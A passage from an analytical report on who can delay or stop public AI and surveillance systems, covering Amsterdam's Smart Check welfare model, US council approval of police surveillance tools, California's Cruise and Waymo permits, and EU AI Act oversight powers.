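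Smart Check was also no better than caseworkers at finding wrongful claims. The city had built it to send fewer people to investigators, but it sent more, and the share of those cases that merited investigation barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, since more than half the cases in the training data merited investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

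Some of this evidence is disputed. Openresearch Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It gives no figures, so the reporters' counts, which come from the city's own data, are more convincing on accuracy. But privacy law meant city staff had to run the reporters' tests, and they could not reproduce all of their earlier results. The two accounts of bias are closer than they look, because with so few applications a gap of 22 percent could partly be due to chance.

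The reporters' publications also differ on how the pilot worked. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening. If so, the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier record, which is a weaker test.

### How a non-specialist could end it

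Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said afterwards that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the project wanted perhaps twelve more months to refine it. In late November 2023, Groot Wassink told the city council he had decided to end the pilot.

He overruled the project team without disputing anything technical. The city had required that Smart Check not cause unintended discrimination, and the team could not show that the model met this condition. The pilot therefore worked as a form of postponement power, delaying full use of the model until the specialists had produced the evidence, so their uncertainty counted against the model. If Smart Check had already been screening every application permanently, the same inconclusive finding might have led to another year of study while it kept running. The pilot arrangement resembles the prior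 approval that some American city councils hold over police surveillance technology, except that in Amsterdam the same executive ran the pilot and judged it.

It also helped that the results could be understood without technical knowledge. An alderman can see that a model wrongly flags women more often than men, or that it produces more investigations without finding more errors per hundred investigations, without understanding how a boosting machine works. He still depends on someone to calculate those rates and report them honestly. Groot Wassink also had advice from de Zwart, who recommended in early November that the city stop using the model because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk.

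The pilot was also fairly easy to stop. Caseworkers could take the screening back, and no applicant depended on the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, a small loss compared with the savings from Robodebt that ministers had already put in their budget.

Continuing the pilot was politically riskier than stopping it. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes mounting political pressure before the project ended. An alderman in a country without the child-care benefits scandal might have given the team its twelve months, so the decision to stop can't be credited entirely to the pilot's design.

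The city council was the last to get involved. In early 2024 a council committee received the final evaluation, and two parties, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session on how the model worked and how to establish bias. After that session, on 17 April, the council agreed with the alderman's decision. By then it knew enough to debate Smart Check properly, but a debate before the pilot would have mattered more.

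### Whether the Participation Council should have prevailed

On one reading, this is how oversight should work. The city tried the model on a limited number of people, measured the results and dropped it before it could affect many more. De Koning had liked the project partly because the city was prepared to find out that it did not work.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, saw it differently. Her group had objected twenty months before the alderman stopped the pilot, partly because the system might discriminate. If the city had listened, it would have saved much of the money and avoided testing the model on nearly 1,600 people who needed help. IJmker thought the city could have spent the money on more staff to deal with residents in person.

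The Participation Council had raised two objections. One was about whether the model would be biased, and a pilot was a reasonable way to test that. The other was about whether the city should profile every applicant to find a small minority, a political question that would have remained even if the model were perfectly fair. The city council was the right body to decide it, and could have debated it in 2022 if someone had passed on the advice with a request for a vote. The Participation Council needed a way to escalate its objection to the city council more than it needed a veto.

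A veto would also have protected the existing system from scrutiny. The city discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to compare with them, and it went back to those caseworkers when it dropped the model. For this reason, Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet replied that her group had always said the old system discriminated. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

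It is also unclear whether Smart Check could ever have passed. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), from the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), summarises TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) and concludes that quantitative fairness measures can help to assess discrimination but cannot prove or prevent it on their own. If so, no set of rates could have given the alderman certainty, and someone would always have had to judge how much doubt was acceptable. This favours leaving the final decision with a politician, but it also means that the team was working towards a standard that its tests could not meet.

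### What the city did next

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city has not given up algorithms in general. In October 2023, weeks before the alderman's announcement, the municipality told its audit office that doing without them was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

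Since July 2025 the city has used a tool to check requests from people with low incomes for local tax relief, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. The tool picks out the requests that qualify, and an employee makes the final decision. Because it identifies people to help rather than investigate, it is closer to de Zwart's proposal for an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The Participation Council can't comment on the tool because the city discontinued the council in 2024.

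## City councils that must approve police surveillance technology

Amsterdam's city council first heard of Smart Check in the month its pilot was due to start. Some American cities have laws meant to prevent this for surveillance technology, which bar the police from buying or using a new tool until the elected council has approved it. Many of these laws follow Community Control Over Police Surveillance, a model from the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights organisation. Hofer (2017), in *City of Berkeley*, told officials there that the model's main requirements are public debate before anyone seeks funding and a finding by local leaders that the benefits outweigh the costs.

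Police need the council's approval in advance, so they cannot go ahead with a surveillance technology if the council does not act. Councils can hold this power because they control their own police departments, whereas California's cities have no such power over the driverless taxis on their streets.

### How Oakland's ordinance works

Oakland passed its law in 2018. It covers devices and software that collect or analyse information about identifiable people, including licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors and body-worn cameras. The procedure below comes from Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021).

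Before applying for a grant or asking for bids, city staff must notify the chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission, a standing body that advises the council. They then write an impact report and a use policy. The report explains how the technology works, where the police would use it, what it costs, what alternatives they considered, and how it has performed elsewhere. The policy sets binding rules on who may use the technology and for what, how long they may keep the data, and who else may see it.

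The commission has 90 days to recommend that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy. If it misses the deadline, staff can take the policy to the council anyway, so the commission cannot block a tool by delaying. The council then votes in public. To approve the policy, it must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. The police need another vote to use the technology for a new purpose or in a new place.

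Tools the city already had could stay in use until the council voted on them. The police can also use a tool without approval in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and at some events that draw 10,000 people or more. They must stop using it when the emergency or event ends, report to the commission, and return any equipment within seven days unless the council approves it or grants more time. The council cannot approve face recognition or software that predicts crime, because the ordinance bans both.

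Each year, staff report on how they used each technology, whom they shared data with, what complaints they received and whether it worked. The commission advises the council to continue, stop or change the policy, and the council reconsiders its original finding. The police must stop using the technology if the council sets that finding aside, but after the first approval they can continue if the council does nothing.

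Anyone may ask a court to order the city to comply with the ordinance. A person whom the police have watched in violation of the rules can recover at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. City employees who report a violation are legally protected from retaliation. But when San Diego's council wrote its own law, it voted to cap the legal fees at $15,000, according to the San Diego Reader.

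### Technical advice that councils can reject

In Oakland, Seattle and San Diego, city staff write the main report on a tool that a city department wants, and a separate group reviews it. In San Diego, the reviewer is the Privacy Advisory Board. In Seattle, it is a working group of seven, most of whom represent marginalised communities, according to Government Technology. The working group writes an assessment of how each tool would affect civil liberties.

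The councils can reject this advice, and some have. In June 2023 San Diego's board advised against reviving a network of streetlight cameras, and one member told the council that it did not know enough to vote for the plan. Two months later the council approved the cameras by 7 votes to 2 and licence-plate readers by 6 to 3 (Axios, *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*, 2023). In October 2024 Seattle's council approved street cameras and software for a police control room. According to The Urbanist, the city's civil rights office and most of the working group had objected.

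Advisers' recommendations sometimes do not reach the council in a usable form. In South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023), security researcher Cynthia Spiess described a letter to the council from the city's chief technology officer. The letter left out all of the working group's recommendations on the grounds that police policy or the impact reports already dealt with them. Only one council member raised the omission. The chief technology officer must explain any disagreement with the group in a yearly report, but the council may already have voted by then.

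Most of this advice concerns privacy and civil liberties, which elected councillors are well placed to weigh against the need to reduce crime. They are less able to judge what a piece of software can do, and depend on the police, the vendor and a small advisory group to tell them.

### The algorithms that Seattle's law missed

*Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) studies Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance and compares it with efforts in five other cities. The paper finds that a gap in the ordinance's definitions left the algorithms in many surveillance technologies hard to see.

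A licence-plate reader photographs a car, uses software to read the characters on the plate, and compares them with a list of wanted vehicles. An impact report could describe the camera, the storage and the staff's access in full without mentioning how often the software mistakes a B for an 8. The council would then approve the system without knowing how many drivers the police might stop by mistake.

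Young and colleagues recommend that laws distinguish more finely between kinds of analytic and information systems, and that cities include risk-assessment tools in their reviews. Seattle still faced a similar problem when its council considered the street cameras. The police said they might use software that recognises objects and clothing, and The Urbanist reported a warning that it would be hard to know what else the software could do.

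Oakland's ordinance goes further, requiring impact reports to list the "logic or algorithm used" and consider whether the technology is biased. But the police may be unable to provide this information if the vendor will not share it with them.

### Long reviews and few refusals

San Diego had good reason to want a council vote before departments use surveillance technology. The city installed streetlight cameras in 2016 to monitor traffic, but the police began using them to investigate crimes in 2018, and the city turned them off in 2020 after protests. Its 2022 ordinance gave departments one year to get approval for every surveillance technology they already used.

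They identified about 300, including more than 70 that the police used, according to the Times of San Diego. By July 2023 none had reached the council. KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology* (2023) reports that some council members feared essential services would have to stop, because departments could not use anything unapproved after the deadline. The council unanimously postponed the deadline to September 2026 and narrowed the definition to exclude harmless items such as software for tracking complaints. Privacy campaigners generally supported the extra time but complained that some of the changes came at the last minute.

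In January 2024 the council amended the law further, exempting security cameras at public facilities, a police database that federal border officers can also consult, and city staff on federal task forces, as Courthouse News reported. By then only one system had completed the review, which had taken eight months, according to The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024). City officials blamed the delays on the law's wording, while some campaigners blamed the city, which had not produced a full list of its technologies and had left a seat on the privacy board empty.

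Both explanations are plausible, but even a well-run city would have struggled with the workload. If the board had reviewed ten technologies every eight months, 300 would have taken twenty years. Seattle's ordinance also covers technologies that departments already use, and each one needs its own impact report, according to Government Technology.

Outright refusals have been rare in both cities. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* shows that the council approved every group of technologies submitted to it. In December 2025, San Diego's council approved all 54 police use policies it voted on in one meeting, 52 unanimously, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). The two contested policies were for streetlight cameras and licence-plate readers.

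A council vote in Oakland has not settled the terms on which the police use their cameras. In December 2025 the council voted 7–1 for a $2.25 million contract to keep nearly 300 licence-plate cameras and add new features. Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) reported the following August that nobody had signed it. The existing cameras kept running, possibly under an older agreement with the state highway patrol, but the police did not get the additions they had called necessary, and any new protections in the contract were not yet in force.

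### San Diego withdraws its approval

Flock Safety, the company named in Oakland's unsigned contract, supplies licence-plate cameras to police departments across the country. Police can search the camera records for a car's past movements and receive alerts when a wanted vehicle passes. Departments can also share these records with one another, and by 2026 many residents feared that federal immigration agents would use them.

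San Diego's council still kept its cameras in June 2026, but on 16 November it voted unanimously to withdraw permission for the police to use them. The vote was part of the annual review, which the council's president had moved up from December. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) gives as the immediate reason an internal investigation in which the police had used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having a relationship. Nobody suspected the woman of a crime.

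Before that, outside agencies had been able to search the city's records for months, which the police chief called "an honest miss". Two men had sued, saying they were falsely arrested after a mistaken match, and another man said a misidentification had led police to shoot him. Courts had not yet ruled on these claims. The police denied any misuse and said the cameras had helped solve 941 cases since 2023.

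The annual review was better for stopping the cameras than for finding out what was wrong with them. It gave the council a scheduled chance to change its mind without having to prove that anyone had broken the law, but journalists and lawsuits supplied much of the evidence. When a council member asked why the police had not disclosed that they could track people who were not suspects, the chief said he did not know.

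The cameras also stayed on their poles after the vote. The city still had to agree with Flock on their removal, and the cameras were tied to a separate streetlight contract.

### What other councils decided

Many councils decided through ordinary contract votes, where a technology can stay in use by default instead of needing prior approval. In Morehead, Kentucky, both Flock contracts renewed automatically unless the city acted, according to LEX 18's *Morehead won't renew Flock contracts as city weighs what's next*. The council voted to let them expire, partly because ending them early would have cost about $35,000.

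A council does not need engineers to demand better evidence about license plate cameras, and some have refused to accept the cameras without it. Vista, California, unanimously rejected them in 2025. The Coast News' *Vista council rejects license plate readers, requests more data* reports that members doubted the safeguards against illegal data sharing and that the sheriff's staff had brought no figures on how well the cameras worked elsewhere. Lebanon, Ohio, already had cameras, so its council sent Flock more than 50 questions. When the company missed the deadline, the council had the cameras switched off and covered with bags. According to WVXU's *Lebanon chooses to keep its Flock cameras bagged, opts against terminating contract* (2026), a later motion to end the contract failed 4–3, but the cameras stayed covered. One member who was satisfied with Flock's answers still wanted them written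 into a contract.

Other councils kept the cameras but set limits. Oklahoma City renewed its contract 5–3 after the police left a national sharing system and agreed to keep data for 7 days instead of 30, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma City Council renews license plate reader contract despite pushback* (2026). Berkeley renewed for one year but refused drones, extra cameras and new investigative software. Its mayor said she did not trust Flock or the federal government with the data, according to KTVU's *Berkeley renews Flock but blocks significant expansion of network*.

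Cancelling a contract does not always end the surveillance. The Los Angeles police had dropped Flock over privacy concerns but were preparing to install hundreds of license plate readers from a competitor, Axon, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Santa Ana suspends its Flock license plate reader camera system* (2026). Santa Ana's council, by contrast, voted 6–0 to end its contracts with both Flock and Motorola.

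Seattle resumed expanding its street cameras, which Axon manages, before fixing the problems an audit had found. The council had approved more cameras in 2025, but the new mayor, Katie Wilson, delayed the expansion and commissioned the audit from New York University's Policing Project. The auditors found that some police rules for the cameras were unwritten, informal or still in draft, and made 19 recommendations. In South Seattle Emerald's *Wilson Restarts Police Camera Expansion* (2026), the chair of the council's public safety committee says he had known about the draft policies since mid-2024, before the council first approved the cameras. Wilson restarted the expansion the day after publishing the audit, though she expected the improvements to take up to six months. Days later the council was considering its own limits on the expansion, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle residents express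 concerns over CCTV rollout* (2026).

### Whether the vote is worth the delay

The approval figures from Seattle and San Diego may make the process look more like a formality than it is. They leave out tools that departments changed or abandoned before asking for a vote, as some German project teams did when they trimmed their plans before review. They also count a renewal with strict limits as a simple approval. San Diego's police could keep plate records for only 30 days, while several nearby cities allowed a year. But two other nearby cities also had a 30-day limit, so the ordinance may not be the reason for San Diego's.

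San Diego's reversal is better evidence that the power is real. The council approved the cameras in December and withdrew them eleven months later, against its police chief's advice. Public pressure was intense by then, and a council without an ordinance could have cancelled the contract, as Santa Ana's did. But the annual review made it harder for San Diego's council to avoid deciding whether to keep the cameras.

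Police and some councillors object that delay also harms people. Richmond, California, turned off its license plate readers in December 2025 as a precaution and voted 4–3 the following March to extend the contract. Councilmember Cesar Zepeda said that in the meantime the police had been unable to help a trafficked teenager during the few hours she was in the city, according to KTVU's *Richmond votes to extend Flock cameras amid privacy concerns* (2026). Oakland's ordinance partly answers this objection with its 90-day limit and emergency exemption, but the exemption helps little if the police have no equipment installed when an emergency begins.

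The harm done by a delay is hard to measure because police departments usually count the cases in which cameras helped, including those they might have solved anyway. Crime trends can also mislead. KVCR's *Perris council votes to suspend a two year, $615,000 contract with Flock* (2026) cites sheriff's office statistics showing that vehicle theft in Perris, California, has fallen by 60 percent since 2022. The city did not agree to its camera contract until March 2024, so some of the fall may have come before the cameras.

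Seattle should eventually have better evidence. University of Pennsylvania researchers are evaluating its cameras and control-room software, and their final report is due at the end of 2027, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle CCTV audit decision potentially delayed after 'miscommunication'*. That is three years after the council approved the technology. A council that has to vote before such evidence exists could approve a tool for a fixed period, with the approval lapsing unless the council votes to renew it.

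## California's driverless taxis: state regulators, fire chiefs and police

Driverless taxis in California don't need a city's approval before they operate, so in 2023 San Francisco's fire chief had to ask the state to delay the expansion of two fleets, General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo. The state refused. Two and a half months later, another state agency ordered Cruise's driverless cars off the road because one had dragged a pedestrian and the company had left the dragging out of its account to regulators.

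### Who permits a driverless taxi

A driverless taxi company needs two state permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars can drive safely on public roads with nobody at the wheel, and approves where, when and how fast they may drive. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The company must hold the DMV's permit to get the Commission's (California Public Utilities Commission, *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares*, 2023). If the DMV suspends its permit, the Commission's lapses too. The DMV is the technical authority, while the Commission, whose five appointed members also oversee utilities, is closer to a general one.

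The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates the vehicles themselves. It collects crash reports from self-driving companies and can exempt a new model from some federal standards, as Cruise had requested for a vehicle called the Origin.

Cities can enforce traffic law and local ordinances. Los Angeles also wanted the power to issue permits, but the California Public Utilities Commission refused to delegate it in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). Cruise had argued that complaints about how its cars performed belonged to the DMV and complaints about where they picked people up belonged to local traffic officers. Under this division, a city could take a complaint to several offices without finding one that had to act on it.

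### Fifty-five reports from the fire department

San Francisco's fire department had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its crews or equipment by 8 August 2023, most of them since May, according to Mission Local (2023), which published the reports. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, a presentation to the Commission by Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), sorted about 50 such reports into five types. Cars had blocked engines responding to emergencies, blocked fire station doors, driven into places where crews were working, hit or nearly hit people and equipment, and moved unpredictably near emergency scenes.

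In January a Cruise car kept advancing on firefighters and their hoses until a firefighter smashed its window. In June a driverless car trapped a fire engine in its station for more than eight minutes, although the crew had reached a Waymo employee remotely. In July a Cruise car stopped outside a burning, occupied apartment building, blocking both places where a truck could have raised its ladder. The worst day was 21 March, when a windstorm brought down a record number of trees and the fire department filed four reports. Two Cruise cars drove through caution tape that day and caught fallen transit wires, which were not live, on their roofs.

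The police had similar trouble. At a fire in February, an officer shouted at a Waymo car that was about to roll over a hose. Police officers also directed traffic around stalled cars, work that the fire department called essential to its operations. In its presentation, the city reported almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless service began and said the true number was probably much higher. It gave no separate count for the police.

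Crews could see the danger but usually had no way to move the car.

The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the commissioners on 7 August that she was not trying to stop the technology and would never have the power to, Mission Local (2023) reported. She and her colleagues wanted the Commission to expand the service in steps, and only after the companies had shown with public data that they could stay out of emergency crews' way. In effect, they were asking the Commission to use a power to postpone on their behalf.

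### The companies' figures

Cruise responded at the same meeting by citing incident rates. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023) records Prashanthi Rao Raman, a Cruise vice-president, saying that the company's cars had driven more than 3 million miles. She said they had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions, and 73 percent fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury. She also said that 177 cars had become stuck between 1 January and 18 July and needed staff to retrieve them, about one for every 11,500 miles, and that the rate had fallen to one for every 30,000 miles by June. According to Raman, no passengers were hurt in these events.

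These figures look less reassuring per day than per mile. There were 177 retrievals in 199 days, or almost one a day. Cruise's chief executive had told investors that the city could take several thousand of his cars, perhaps ten times the number then in service. Ten times the driving would mean about nine retrievals a day at the period's average rate, or three or four at June's rate. The count also excluded any car that blocked a fire engine and then drove off by itself or under remote guidance, because nobody had to fetch it.

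Waymo pointed out that more than 900 San Francisco police officers and firefighters had attended its training sessions. The city replied that the sessions did not address the current problems. It thought the cars and the remote staff who advised them needed better training, since both companies had blamed some incidents on the staff's mistakes.

### What the fire chief's evidence could show

A fire captain who finds a driverless car where the ladder should go knows how long it stayed there and what the crew had to do instead. Knowing this requires expertise in firefighting, not software. But the reports do not count the emergencies that passed without trouble. The city's busiest engine alone answers about 9,100 calls a year, so the reported incidents affected only a small share of the department's work. The reports also do not show how often human drivers get in the way. Most of them date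 from months when the companies were increasing their activity, so the rise in reports does not mean that the cars were getting worse.

The reports therefore couldn't settle whether driverless cars were more dangerous overall than human drivers. They did show that the same failures kept happening, that crews could not end them, and that the companies' staff sometimes took several minutes to do so, when a fire can double in size in one minute. This was good evidence for delaying expansion until the companies fixed the problem, and a comparison with human drivers would have added little to that decision.

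Cruise and Waymo would not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly or impeded emergency crews, so San Francisco used public crash reports to estimate how often Cruise's cars were in collisions that caused injury. It concluded that the rate was much higher than for the average human driver. The Commission found serious faults in this analysis, which appeared to rest on four collisions in about 790,000 miles. Three of the four happened with a safety driver aboard, and three involved another road user running into the back of the Cruise car. The criticism was fair, and the city was more convincing when it reported what its crews had seen.

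### The Commission approves the expansion

The Commission agreed that the incidents in San Francisco were hazards, but it called the city's information "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its conclusions. It treated the city's formal protest as an ordinary comment because its procedures do not allow a protest that rests only on policy objections or reopens an earlier decision.

The Commission was applying rules from 2020 that set no standard for how well the cars had to perform, so even with precise figures on blocked fire engines, it would have had no threshold to compare them with. Staff checked whether Cruise had submitted a complete and reasonable plan for passenger safety, and it had. The city wanted limits on fleet size, and wanted driverless taxis kept out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours. The Commission declined, on the grounds that the DMV had authority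 over the cars' technical ability and had already approved Cruise to operate across the city at all hours.

Cruise's application drew 39 letters of support, many from business and technology groups and some from the National Federation of the Blind and other disability organisations, whose members stood to gain from driverless cars.

On 10 August, after six and a half hours of public comment, the Commission approved both companies' expansion by 3 votes to 1, with one member absent, Mission Local reported. Its president, Alice Reynolds, said that the Commission had to decide on the evidence and within the proper scope of its authority, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Commissioner John Reynolds, a lawyer for Cruise from 2019 to 2021, did not recuse himself. He acknowledged that the Commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but voted in favour because he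 believed the cars could make roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma, who dissented, thought the vote premature. She said that the absence of an injury so far "isn't the end of the inquiry", according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposed the expansion.

The missing data thus counted against the people asking for a delay. In Amsterdam, the alderman ended Smart Check because his team could not show that it was fair, whereas in California the city had to show that the taxis were unsafe, using information that the companies held. The California Public Utilities Commission could have required that information before it voted. In November 2024, fifteen months after the expansion, its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) set new rules for reporting incidents and collisions.

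However, a refusal would have changed less on the streets than one might expect from the argument. Cruise could already carry passengers for free anywhere in the city at any hour, and the DMV had already allowed it to run a full commercial fleet. The vote let it charge for all those rides, which gave it a reason to add more cars. San Francisco asked the Commission to suspend the approval while the city sought a rehearing. In the city's announcement, Nicholson said the companies now had no incentive to keep working on the problem.

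### The crash of 2 October and Cruise's account of it

At about 9.30pm on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

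Cruise met DMV officials and the highway patrol the next day and showed them video from the car. The video ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

Cruise also left out the dragging when one of its officials telephoned a California Public Utilities Commission analyst the day after the crash, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*. The Commission received the full video on 19 October, after formally requesting information. Five days later, Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared" the full video with regulators. A filing in the Commission's case against the company calls that statement misleading.

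Both state regulators therefore relied on the company for the facts about its own crash, much as Australia's Ombudsman had relied on the departments that ran Robodebt. The DMV had the technical knowledge to interpret the video, but there was footage it had never seen. Having more than one overseer helped because another agency knew enough to expose the gap. But the same overlap had made it harder for the city to get an answer in August.

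### The DMV suspends Cruise

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial driverless service and driverless testing, with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four provisions of state regulations. The DMV suspended the commercial permit under two of them, on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It suspended the testing permit under the other two, on the grounds that Cruise's conduct had made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public and that road safety required an immediate halt.

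Cruise could request a hearing, but that would not pause either order. The suspension had no fixed end. To have it lifted, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had corrected the deficiencies that led to it, and the department gave the company a list of steps to follow. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver aboard. Police could now impound any Cruise car that ran under a suspended permit.

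The DMV's evidence about the cars came from a single crash. It did not know how often per mile Cruise's cars pulled over with a person underneath, and it wrote in its order only that the vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely. That was enough to justify suspension because the failure was grave, had played a part in a serious accident, and could plausibly happen again in any car running the same software. Nicholson's reports described many more events, but these involved less harm and no concealment. The DMV could suspend cars it judged unsafe even if no one had been injured, and her reports could at least have prompted it to investigate before October.

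Cruise soon went further than the order required and halted driverless operations everywhere to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It later dismissed nine executives over the crash (Lincoln Daily News) and paid the woman $8 million (SFist, 2024).

The California Public Utilities Commission's penalty, in June 2024, was a much smaller $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the Commission ordered it to explain why it should not pay more. Cruise also agreed to send the Commission and the federal agency reports on its collisions in California (Claims Journal, 2024). The Commission rejected calls for an independent investigation. Cruise's permit to carry passengers stayed suspended, with no date set for its return, according to NBC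 Bay Area.

The fine was trivial for a company that had just paid $8 million to one person. Losing the right to operate was a much heavier penalty, and only the state could impose it. San Francisco's city attorney welcomed the suspension and again asked the Commission to reverse its August decision (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

### New powers for police and fire crews

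California has since given local responders some of the control they lacked in 2023. On 28 April 2026 it approved new DMV regulations, which also put a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, into effect. The table lists the main powers, as described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, is the source for the 72-hour limit and for 1 July 2026 as the date from which police could issue notices.

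| Power | Who can use it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law | Respond within 72 hours |
| Direct line to the operator | Police, fire and other emergency crews | Answer within 30 seconds |
| Emergency area order | A local emergency official | Within two minutes, direct its cars to leave the area, and keep others out |

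An area order, or "geofencing directive", is an electronic message that closes part of the map to the cars during an emergency. It would have suited many of the fires in the 2023 reports, where cars drove towards hoses or parked beside engines. An emergency in the area is reason enough to send one, and emergency officials are best able to recognise an emergency. They don't have to prove how often the cars cause problems or explain why. Because the order is limited in area and time, a mistaken one does far less damage than suspending a whole fleet.

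An emergency zone is less useful when a car cannot move. The company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, but a stalled car may not be able to. An engine trapped in its own station also needs help sooner than an official can draw a zone around it. The direct line is meant for such cases, but an answer within 30 seconds does not itself move the car. The crew that waited eight minutes in June 2023 had already reached someone at Waymo. The new regulations also require companies to give responders access to a manual override, which may have helped that crew most. A storm like the one in March 2023 would test all of these measures at once, because officials would have to mark many areas while remote staff dealt with a surge of calls.

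The DMV enforces the rules. If a car enters or stays in a closed area, the department may restrict or suspend the company's permit. It can also limit a fleet's size or speed, or where and in what weather it operates. These powers make a proportionate response easier. If a fleet keeps blocking fire engines, the DMV can now cap its size instead of shutting it down. But a fire chief who wants such a cap still has to persuade the DMV.

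Police notices could help her do so. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, doubted that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean much to a large company. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he said the argument that keeping score might be motivation enough had some validity, but that what mattered was what happened as a result. The regulations also require companies to report how many miles their cars drive and how often they become immobilised. The DMV can use these figures to calculate how often each fleet's cars are immobilised per mile, which San Francisco could not do in 2023.

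## The EU AI Act: market inspectors and fundamental-rights bodies

San Francisco's fire chief could send her reports to the state, but they didn't oblige anyone to test the cars. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives some public bodies the right to have an AI system tested. For example, an equality body that suspects a system of discriminating can obtain documents about it and, if they don't settle the matter, have a national inspector test it. The equality body cannot halt the system, but the inspector can order it off the market at the end of a procedure, and the organisation using it can switch it off at once.

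The Act regulates AI much as EU law regulates toys and lifts. Providers have to meet a list of requirements before they sell a "high-risk" system, and national inspectors, called market surveillance authorities, check systems already on sale. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, exam marking and decisions on public benefits. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have been high-risk. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the Act, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and Robodebt applied a formula that officials had written.

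*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. Nobody has yet used the full procedure described here. The provisions come from the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked.

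### Who can do what

| Who | Main powers and duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's human overseer | Can intervene in a high-risk system or stop it with a built-in control | 14 |
| The deployer | Must suspend its use of a system that may present a risk, and report it | 26(5) |
| Market surveillance authority | Can evaluate a system, order its correction, withdrawal or recall, and ban it nationally | 79–83 |
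| Equality, data-protection and similar bodies | Can obtain documents and ask for a technical test | 77 |
| Scientific panel | Can alert the European Commission to a risky general-purpose model | 90 |
| European Commission | Can investigate such a model, require its provider to restrict or recall it, and impose fines | 91–93, 101 |

The provider must build the stop control, and the deployer must assign it to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must suspend use once it has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must tell the inspector and the provider or distributor without undue delay. It must report a "serious incident" immediately. The term covers deaths, serious injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory hiring tool could cause one.

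Inspectors can demand the provider's documents and the data it used to train and test the system. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. They can act against a system that breaks the Act's requirements, one that the provider wrongly classed as low-risk, or one that lacks the right paperwork. They must also act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. They can order a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system that deployers already have.

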